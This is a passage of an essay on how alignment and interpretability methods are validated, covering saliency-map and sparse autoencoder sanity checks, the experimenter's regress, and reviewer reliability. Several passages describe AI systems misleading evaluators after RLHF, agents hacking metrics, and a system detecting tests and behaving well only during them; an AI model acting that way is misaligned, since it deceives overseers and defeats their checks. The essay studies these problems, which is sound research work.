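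Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient each highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Guided BackProp had passed, so this kind of test gave them no reason to prefer the gradient. They still agreed that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model.

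The two findings are compatible. Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned, but on ordinary photographs of a single object, its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Someone debugging a classifier for such photographs would still learn little from the map. The newer experiment has an advantage because its designers knew what the correct map should show, but they present the results mainly as example maps, which readers again have to judge by eye.

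Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That goes further than the test allows. The test can rule out a map that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a map marks the right pixels, because a map that turned into a different meaningless pattern whenever the weights changed would also pass.

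### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To interpret a neuron in a language model, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and read the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly. If those sentences share a theme, the neuron seems to represent it.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to represent historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In the sentences from novels that most activated it, characters were pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear but misleading explanation of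 the neuron.

The researchers then measured how easily people find such themes. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how they were chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, and others were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons but in only 14 percent of the random sets. On its own, this result would have been good evidence for interpreting neurons by their top sentences.

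But the researchers also included random directions. BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and each neuron in this experiment is one of them. A random direction combines all 768 with random weights, so there is no particular reason to expect it to represent a concept. Annotators found patterns for 82 percent of these directions.

A short calculation shows how much the choice of control matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a neuron represents a single concept, and that every such neuron would show a pattern. If neurons without a concept resembled random sets of sentences, they would show a pattern 14 percent of the time, and seeing one should raise her confidence to 88 percent:

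1 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 0.88

If they resembled random directions, the figure would be 82 percent, and the same ten sentences should raise her confidence only to 55 percent. The control measures how often she would see such a pattern if the neuron meant nothing.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to BERT giving similar sentences similar numbers, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also covers only a narrow range of English, which is why the theme changed with the collection. The annotators contributed too, since some reported patterns more readily than others. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 annotations, and another recorded 23 in 40. The researchers still found some directions that tracked the same words in all four collections, and they recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

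Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a different technique, which changes part of a model's internal activity to see what that part does, can also produce interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. A test for illusions can be wrong, so researchers need to know how often it rejects good explanations as well as how often it catches bad ones.

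### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron activations, which they call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network meant to separate these concepts.

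One layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, represents each word or part of a word as 2,304 numbers, called activations. A typical sparse autoencoder for this layer has 73,728 features, or 32 for every number. It rebuilds the activations as a sum:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of 2,304 numbers, and each z is how strongly the feature is active. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum accurate while keeping few features active at once, perhaps 160 of the 73,728. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept. Training does not name the features, so researchers read the text that activates each one and describe what it has in common, or have a language model do so. The same procedure had misled people about BERT's neurons, and here researchers apply it to directions that a network has learned.

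Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, recount how the method spread. In 2023, two teams used it on small models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Others then extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. By 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, were already starting from the premise that sparse autoencoders were "an effective technique" for discovering interpretable features. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind said in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

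Clear examples are weak evidence when researchers can choose them from so many features. If only one feature in a thousand were easy to interpret, this autoencoder would still supply about 74 good examples, more than enough for a paper.

Researchers had also put the features to practical use. They had removed bias from a classifier, found misaligned tendencies in a model trained on preferences, and stopped a model from writing a particular kind of code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) calls these results promising, but notes that each came from a detailed study of a single example and that the rigour of the comparisons varied.

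### Similar scores from untrained models

Researchers had begun to score features automatically to avoid relying on chosen examples. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It then receives new passages with certain words marked, and uses the description to predict whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. If its answers are usually correct, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

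In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of the models with random weights, which could not use language. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. The scores fell to about the level of chance in another version, where every word became fresh random noise each time it appeared. So the scoring procedure could produce low scores, but it often did not do so for models that had learned nothing.

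One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers". Its top passages were about coaches at a tennis club, training equipment and running shoes. The feature was probably just detecting a string of letters, but its automatic description began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds like a concept. Such a feature scores well because it is easy to describe and predict.

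Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average interpretability score did not show when they measured how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers say that sparse autoencoders may still capture something real in trained models, but that high average scores are not enough to show it.

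They also suggest that random models score so well because language is already made up of many rare ingredients, and a random network may preserve that structure or even strengthen it. A sparse autoencoder could then be describing the random network accurately. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about untrained image classifiers. When a trained and a random model give the same result, the result is not evidence of learning, but the method has not necessarily failed.

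Bricken and colleagues had already run this control in 2023. They compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and the scores differed clearly. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The original control was sound for that one-layer model, but researchers would have needed to repeat it as they moved to larger ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

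Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze each feature's direction at its random starting value. In another, they froze the weights that determine what activates each feature, also at random values. In a third, they let the directions change but kept them fairly close to where they started. If good scores require learned features, these versions should score much lower than a fully trained autoencoder.

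| Measure | What a high score is supposed to mean | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The features capture most of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Individual features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Changing features makes a precise change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

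Without the last column, an interpretability score of 0.90 looks excellent. With it, full training appears to have added 0.03.

The third version is a less strict control than it sounds. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target unrelated to its starting point (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Features in this version could therefore have learned quite a lot. The versions with completely frozen parts are better evidence on this point, although their other parts could still be trained.

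In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had created, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. Some features were far more common than others, as in real models. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features but accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other designs almost none.

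Heap and colleagues found near-perfect recovery in their own artificial test, given suitable settings. They used two features for every number in the activations, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32. Korznikov and colleagues argue that 32 is more realistic because the autoencoders people train on real models are at least that large. But researchers choose the size of an autoencoder, and nobody knows how many concepts a model holds. The usefulness of an artificial test therefore depends on how well its designers guessed what real data are like.

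### A task that needs no judgement about features

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were valuable, they should already help with some task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. Success on such a task would not depend on anyone's opinion of a feature.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. They compared their method with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

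Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the new jailbreaks, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A detector using a single feature could not fit its training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmless from harmful requests very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably also improved the linear probe and made it harder to beat.

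Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They did not call the method useless, and they said that their own experiment would not have been enough to change direction. Other teams had reported similarly disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that sparse autoencoder features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage when combined with them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that "we really wanted SAEs to win" and recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with.

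A random control shows what score to expect if a method has found nothing. But a sparse autoencoder could beat every random version and still lose to a linear probe, so researchers also need a strong alternative to judge whether what the method has found is worth having when another method needs fewer resources.

### What would count as success

Marks disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a better detector, because using only a few concepts may not make harmful requests easier to detect. The experiment also didn't use anyone's understanding of the features. He would consider the test fairer if people could read the features and exclude those that looked irrelevant.

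A member of the DeepMind team replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so it counts against sparse autoencoders if they cannot detect it and linear probes can. He had also taken into account several other failures and known defects in the features. He acknowledged that his team disagreed about how much this one experiment should count.

Researchers disagreed partly because they had hoped for different things. Marks realised that many had wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could search for dangerous concepts. He agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed. He had wanted a rough tool for finding and removing unwanted influences on a model's decisions, and thought that if interpretability was going to be useful at all, it would be in this approximate form.

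In Marks's own best example, he and his colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to correct a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from short biographies. They removed the influence of gender without needing labelled examples that separated it from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the sparse autoencoder technique would succeed on harder ones. He still believes that almost no other method could remove an unwanted influence that is too subtle to delete word by word.

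## Where judgement decided the five cases, and whether the regress can be stopped

In all five cases, people made decisions at every point of judgement. The table gives one important decision at each point.

| Case | Stand-in | Ground truth and metric | Which results count | Reading the results | Extending the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges who have not read the story | Answer keys, judges' accuracy | Which judges to keep | Whether to compare with consultancy or a judge alone | To flaws no judge could recognise |
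| Weak-to-strong training | A small model in place of people | Correct labels, PGR | Which datasets leave a gap to recover | Whether 0.8 on language or 0.1 on reward modelling matters more | To mistakes that people make |
| AI agents raising PGR | Small models choosing between chat replies | Hidden labels, PGR | Which solutions were hacks | Why the production trial gained so little | To research without a score |
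| Automated fixes | Small models with known failures | Benchmarks, share of gap closed | What counts as cheating | How much lost ability is acceptable | To failures without a benchmark |
| Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders | Networks with random weights, artificial data | No answer key, so plausibility or automatic scores | Which examples to show | What a good score from a random network means | To reasoning a model might hide |

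In all five cases, the final conclusion went beyond the data, because nobody had results from the tasks the method was meant for. The cases differ most in what ground truth was available. Where researchers had answer keys, labels or benchmarks, a computer could do much of the scoring, and people argued about what the scores meant. Interpretability researchers had no answer key for the inside of a network, so they went back to judging individual pictures and examples, which is close to the output evaluation that the newer methods were supposed to replace.

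### The regress, premise by premise

Let X be the work people want judged, such as million-line programs, and M be a method for judging it, such as debate.

1. People cannot reliably judge X.
2. M judges X for them.
3. People should trust M only if a test shows that it is reliable on X.
4. Either people judge that test, or another method does and needs a test of its own.

If another method judges the test, the same question arises about that method, and so on without end. If people judge the test, the chain stops with them. That is a problem only if one adds another premise:

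5. People who cannot reliably judge X cannot reliably judge a test of M either.

Premise 5 is not true in general. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide, but an engineer can judge a test of a carbon monoxide alarm. The premise might still be true of alignment, and researchers can measure how often they miss errors in each other's work. The other ways of stopping the regress do not depend on people being good reviewers in general. Each denies one of the premises and has a history outside AI.

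### Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. To rule out local disturbances, he looked for vibrations that appeared in two widely separated bars at the same time. According to Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber counted about seven a day. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, writes that this was 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other experiments detected no gravitational waves.

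Those six results counted against Weber only if the other detectors worked. A good detector responds when gravitational waves arrive. To check that a detector does this, a physicist must already know whether waves are arriving, which she needs a good detector to find out. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying these physicists in 1972, called this the experimenter's regress. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that repeating an experiment does not end the argument, because experimenting is a skill and the usual evidence that someone has done it well is that they got the right result.

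Weber criticised all six failed replications, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. When Collins asked scientists how they decided whom to believe, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, nationality and university. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the question. In his account, the dispute ended because the physicist Richard Garwin set out to end it with an unusually forceful paper. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary report of a negative result "would have just sunk without trace". Feiten sees a gap in Collins's reasoning, since scientists might use personal criteria even when scientific ones are available.

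Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, argues that the evidence justified rejecting Weber's claim. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, whereas Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. They also applied Weber's method to their own data and still found nothing. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were made four hours apart.

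Franklin replies by denying premise 3. A pulse of energy is not a gravitational wave, so the calibration did not show that any detector was reliable on gravitational waves. He thinks a test on something else, together with enough independent checks, can still give good reason to trust an instrument.

The weak point of the calibration is its assumption that the pulses resemble gravitational waves. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins says that calibration need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have denied this resemblance. One physicist did object that a pulse at one end of a bar is different from a wave that acts on the whole bar. Weber accepted the calibration, which showed that his method was worse than his critics' at finding short pulses. Because his method still found more signals, he inferred that real gravitational waves must last longer than physicists had assumed.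 This could have rescued his results, but others could check it, and Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none.

This exchange favours Franklin, because an objection to the stand-in led to a new test instead of an endless argument. But Franklin also reports an episode that favours Collins. Weber had been accused of adjusting his signal threshold until he got the result he wanted, and in 1976 he responded with data in which the excess of coincidences persisted at different thresholds. No one tried to answer this defence, because he had already lost his credibility among physicists. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (Almassi, 2009) describes the dispute as both social and evidential. In a chapter they wrote together in 2016, Franklin and Collins still disagree about how to study such episodes, but no longer about deep principles of knowledge.

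The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, describes other ways to check an instrument. Biologists see the same dense bodies in cells with light microscopes and electron microscopes, which work so differently that it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Repeating an experiment can also correct the results of researchers who stop looking for errors too soon. Einstein and the physicist de Haas stopped looking once their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron agreed with their theory. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value that contradicted their theory.

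Physicists have also corrected their standards of evidence without knowing the right answer in any particular case. In the 1960s they looked for new particles by plotting large numbers of graphs and searching for bumps. They usually accepted a bump that was three standard deviations above the background, which had a 0.27 percent chance of appearing at a given place by luck. Someone then pointed out how many graphs physicists were plotting each year. Across 500 independent places, the chance of at least one such bump is 74 percent:

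1 − (1 − 0.0027)^500 ≈ 0.74

Physicists raised the requirement to four standard deviations, which reduces the figure to about 3 percent. Alignment researchers can make a similar correction when agents try hundreds of methods and report the best.

Alignment researchers can do some of what Franklin's reply requires. They can share their code, and EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with openly available models. Independent instruments are harder to find. In the main Petri audits of the automated fixes, one Claude model both ran the conversations and graded them, and the agents that invented the fixes were also Claude models. Because these models come from the same developer and may share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between instruments that work differently, such as a light microscope and an electron microscope.

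The stand-in is also harder to defend in alignment research. Weber's critics had to show that a pulse affected an aluminium bar in much the same way as a gravitational wave would, but they did not have to worry that gravitational waves would behave differently during a calibration. A capable AI system might detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. Researchers would then need evidence about how the system behaves when it detects no test, which is close to what the calibration was supposed to provide.

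Calibration also depends on earlier knowledge. Before physicists can put a known amount of energy into a bar, they need a reliable way to measure energy. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that this starts another regress, but argues that physicists cut it short by making tentative assumptions and revising them if results conflict with them. She takes this idea from the philosopher Hasok Chang, who developed it in a history of the thermometer.

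### How thermometers came to overrule the senses

People could tell hot from cold before they had thermometers, but not reliably. In *Heat I*, Fowler describes a demonstration in which someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second.

The first temperature instruments were thermoscopes, which showed whether something was hotter or colder but gave no number. People had only their senses to check a thermoscope against. They could see that its liquid rose in water that felt hot and fell in snow. But once they had accepted it, they could use it to correct their senses. If someone warms one hand and chills the other, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, and the two impressions cannot both be right. The thermoscope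 gives the same reading on either side of the bowl and agrees with the senses in all the obvious cases, so it is reasonable to believe it.

Chang calls this self-correction. According to NYU's lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature*, he compares it to wearing scratched glasses that still let him see well enough to notice the scratches. The temperature example counts against premise 5. People who could not judge the temperature of lukewarm water could still choose an instrument that measured it better than they did, because they only had to be right about boiling water and snow.

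Self-correction is part of a wider process that Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which people use imperfect knowledge to improve that same knowledge. One of his examples is Fahrenheit's attempt to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel warms or cools the mixture, which spoils the measurement. It would have no effect if it started at the temperature of the mixture, but that is the temperature Fahrenheit wanted to find. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids and measure the mixture. The experimenter then sets the vessel to the measured temperature and repeats the experiment.

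Suppose the right answer is 60 degrees, and the vessel needs a tenth as much heat as the fluids to warm by one degree. If the vessel starts at temperature V, the thermometer will show:

reading = (60 + 0.1 × V) / 1.1

Starting the vessel at 50 degrees gives a reading of 59.1. Starting it at 59.1 gives 59.9, and the next round gives 59.99. The original guess was 10 degrees off, but each round removes ten elevenths of the remaining error, because the fluids affect the reading ten times as much as the vessel does. If the vessel needed ten times as much heat as the fluids, each round would remove only one eleventh. If the reading always matched the vessel's starting temperature, repeating the procedure would never reduce the error.

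So iteration works only if each round adds information that did not come from the earlier judgement. Weak-to-strong training can do this when the student draws on what it learned in pretraining. But when Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the student mostly copied it, with almost no improvement. Developers could likewise train a second reward model on the first one's scores, and a third on the second's, without removing a mistake that nearly all the raters shared.

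The history of thermometers also shows that an instrument can go wrong between and beyond the points where people have checked it. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. In figures the NYU notes take from Chang, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. An experimenter who had tested them only at 0 and 100 would have no reason to prefer one to another.

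Comparing thermometers shows that at least two of these readings are wrong, even if nobody knows the true temperature. The French physicist Regnault compared thermometers to find their defects, and alignment researchers can compare evaluation methods in the same way. If debate and an interpretability tool give different verdicts on the same program, one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may be right or they may share a flaw.

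An instrument used beyond its tested range can fail without any sign of trouble. The naturalist Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120 degrees Fahrenheit. According to the NYU notes, he trusted this reading because his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But mercury freezes at about −38 degrees Fahrenheit, and the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. He had come to trust the thermometer in milder weather and kept trusting it at temperatures where it no longer worked. An alcohol thermometer would have read very differently, because alcohol stays liquid at much lower temperatures.

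Alignment researchers can start from easy cases that people can judge, such as short programs and simple lies, and they can run many rounds of correction on today's models. But water froze the same way for every generation of thermometer makers, while AI systems keep changing, so a correction that works for one model may fail on the next, as Gmelin's thermometer failed once its mercury froze. Thermometer makers also had centuries to correct their instruments and could usually survive a wrong reading, advantages that alignment researchers may not have.

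Chang writes that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion" of progress, and he does not claim that iteration must lead to it. He judges progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope. Some of these qualities are risky guides in alignment. For example, a team could make its evaluators more consistent by training them all to make the same mistake.

### Successes that anyone can recognise

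Collins himself describes a case where the regress was easy to stop. A scientist named Harrison had great difficulty building two TEA lasers, although he had experience with such lasers and knew experts in the field. But a TEA laser can vaporise concrete, and Collins says there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not", in a passage that Franklin and Collins reprint.

An outcome like this contradicts premise 4. Anyone can see the hole in the concrete, so nobody has to judge a subtle test of the laser or build another instrument to judge it.

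The wider history of science gives some reason for optimism. Scientists have repeatedly come to agree on truths that none of them knew at the start, which is what scalable oversight is supposed to make possible with AI. They managed this in large part because they could judge ideas by outcomes, such as whether an idea solved a practical problem or predicted the result of an experiment. Developers can use outcomes in a similar way when they reward an AI system for writing a program that runs correctly.

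Outcomes do not explain all scientific progress, but the other explanations help less with the regress. Peer review rewards work that other experts approve of, much as RLHF rewards answers that people approve of. In some fields, researchers responded by analysing their data in many ways until they found something publishable. Science has also relied on people who wanted to solve a problem and honestly reported what they found. Alignment researchers cannot assume that an AI system has these motives, since that is part of what they are trying to establish.

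Developers might get more use out of a few outcomes by borrowing from markets. An investor may pay for a promising idea long before anyone knows whether it works, because she will profit if it does. Developers could similarly train a model to forecast experimental results, then reward other models for ideas that change its forecasts. This would give feedback on many more ideas than anyone could test. But the forecasts would have to be right even about untested ideas, where researchers couldn't check them.

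An outcome can stop the regress only if it arrives in time and people agree on what it means. Many everyday alignment failures have such outcomes. If an AI agent deletes the wrong files, its user will probably find out. The outcome of Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders was less clear because Marks disputed whether the task was fair, whereas everyone had agreed beforehand on what the laser should do. For the most dangerous failures, waiting for the outcome is not an option.

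There is also a difference between seeing a success and failing to see a failure. Vaporised concrete is a visible event, whereas an alignment method succeeds when a model does not do something harmful. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, which researchers picked at random from the kind of work it will do. If it really failed 3 times in 10,000, the chance of such a perfect record would be about 5 percent:

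(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

So the researchers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for about 300 failures in a million uses. This bound also holds only if the researchers would recognise every failure in the tests, and under premise 1 they would not do so on the tasks that matter most here.

### What a proof leaves to judgement

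A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tried. It gives grounds to reject premise 3, because people can trust a method because of a proof instead of a test. A program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. People still have to trust the checker, but its core can be short enough for experts to read, and the same checker works for easy and difficult theorems.

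The checker cannot determine whether the theorem states the right property. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this condition, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The team needs to add the condition that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Someone has to notice that this condition is missing, because a proof of the original theorem would not reveal it.

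The proof still makes the job easier. The team's program may be thousands of lines long, but the two conditions fit in a sentence, so a reader who could not check the program may be able to check the conditions and can try them on a few examples. Proof could greatly reduce what people have to judge when alignment researchers can state what they want this precisely. For example, they might want an agent's program never to change files outside a particular folder.

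Properties such as honesty or doing what a user intended have no agreed mathematical definition. A team could prove something about a simpler property, but would then have to judge whether that property was a good proxy. Many proofs also rest on assumptions about the system, such as the one about the estimator's probabilities in prover-estimator debate, and premise 3 applies again to those assumptions.

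### Deciding what counts as a violation

Researchers who check whether a model has broken a rule can compare their results with the rule, but researchers deciding what the rule should be seem to have nothing to compare it with. According to one argument, better experiments could therefore never stop the regress completely. Even a perfectly reliable test for deception would depend on somebody's decision about what deception is. Chen and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they had to tell deception from confusion in a model's answers.

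If a treatment helps 40 percent of patients and a model tells a frightened patient that it "often helps", one reviewer might call this deceptive and another might call it tactful. Both are right about what the model said and how often the treatment works, so a larger experiment would not settle their disagreement.

One reply is that temperature had no independent standard at first either. To mark a scale, a thermometer maker needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, but no one could confirm that the temperature was the same without a thermometer. The NYU notes list some early choices, including the greatest heat of summer and the first night frost. Robert Hooke used the freezing of distilled water in 1663. People could see that this was an improvement without knowing the true temperature, because two makers who used the hottest day of summer in different years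 could get different scales, and a thermoscope could show that one summer had been hotter than the other.

Researchers can find faults in a definition of deception in a similar way. They may discover that two reviewers apply it differently, or that it counts an actor's lines in a play as deception. They can then revise the definition and check whether the new version fails on other cases. Since alignment is about what people want from AI systems, people's considered reactions to clear cases are also direct evidence of what the definition should include.

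This reply is convincing for behaviour that people understand. But agreement among reviewers may show only that a definition is clear. When people cannot tell what a system has done, they have no considered reaction to it. Someone would have to tell them what a million-line program did before they could decide whether it violated their intentions, which brings back premise 1.

Another proposal is to let an AI judge refine the rules without first proving that it is aligned. People would delegate this work if the judge could handle unforeseen cases, behaved predictably in them and let people correct its mistakes. Scientists similarly rely on results they have no time to repeat, partly because their colleagues have to answer for errors.

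Someone would still have to show that the judge met these conditions, and a judge that behaved differently under test might appear to meet them when it did not. So premise 3 still applies to the proposal. The required test may be easier, though, because researchers can check whether a system accepts a correction without first agreeing on every question about what it ought to do.

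## How reliably researchers judge research, compared with outputs

If people misjudge tests of oversight methods as badly as they misjudge an AI system's outputs, the regress has no good stopping point. Some researchers have measured how often people approve wrong answers. Others, mostly outside alignment research, have measured how often reviewers miss errors in papers or disagree with each other. None of these researchers gave the same people both tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they show how each kind of judgement fails.

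### Wrong answers that people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reliably people judged a model's outputs before and after it was trained on human feedback. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

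The researchers paid 35 people to check the answers and 10 computer science and electronic engineering students to check the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could measure false approvals, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

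| Task | What the training rewarded | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Arguments that earlier human judges would have believed | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Replies that users of a chat website would have preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right. After training, evaluators in the first setting were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used their full three minutes on the answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

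The trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and because the programs were harder to read, evaluators relied on those tests even more. Carro and colleagues' single-adviser result from October 2026 suggests that people still struggle to judge claims from a much stronger model.

### A problem that surfaced in the code

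Reviewers for ICLR, a leading AI conference, accepted the 2024 experiment for publication. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes a later attempt to build on it. They reran the setting in the second row of the table and at first got the same pattern. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

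That made them read the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the program cut each one off after 482. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model was given none of the story. The model in training usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could teach little except how to sound convincing.

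When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result was therefore fragile, but the rerun does not establish that the shortened stories alone caused it. The team reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

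Wen and his co-authors told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

The false approvals are still good evidence about output evaluation, since people accepted those wrong answers with the story in front of them, but the cause is now in doubt. The episode is mixed evidence about research evaluation. The conference's reviewers accepted a paper that left out two important facts about its experiment, but other researchers found those facts by running the code. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers, including themselves, could be misled when they spot-check a model's answers.

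### Two committees reading the same papers

We can't tell from one such episode how often reviewers are wrong. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice measured how much its reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence analysed the 2014 experiment, which they had run as the conference's programme chairs. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

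By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found no sign that it had. Of every 100 duplicated papers, both committees accepted about 11, neither accepted about 66, and they disagreed on 23. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35. The committees agreed on about 77 papers mainly because most papers are rejected. A paper accepted by one committee had about an even chance of being rejected by the other.

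Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

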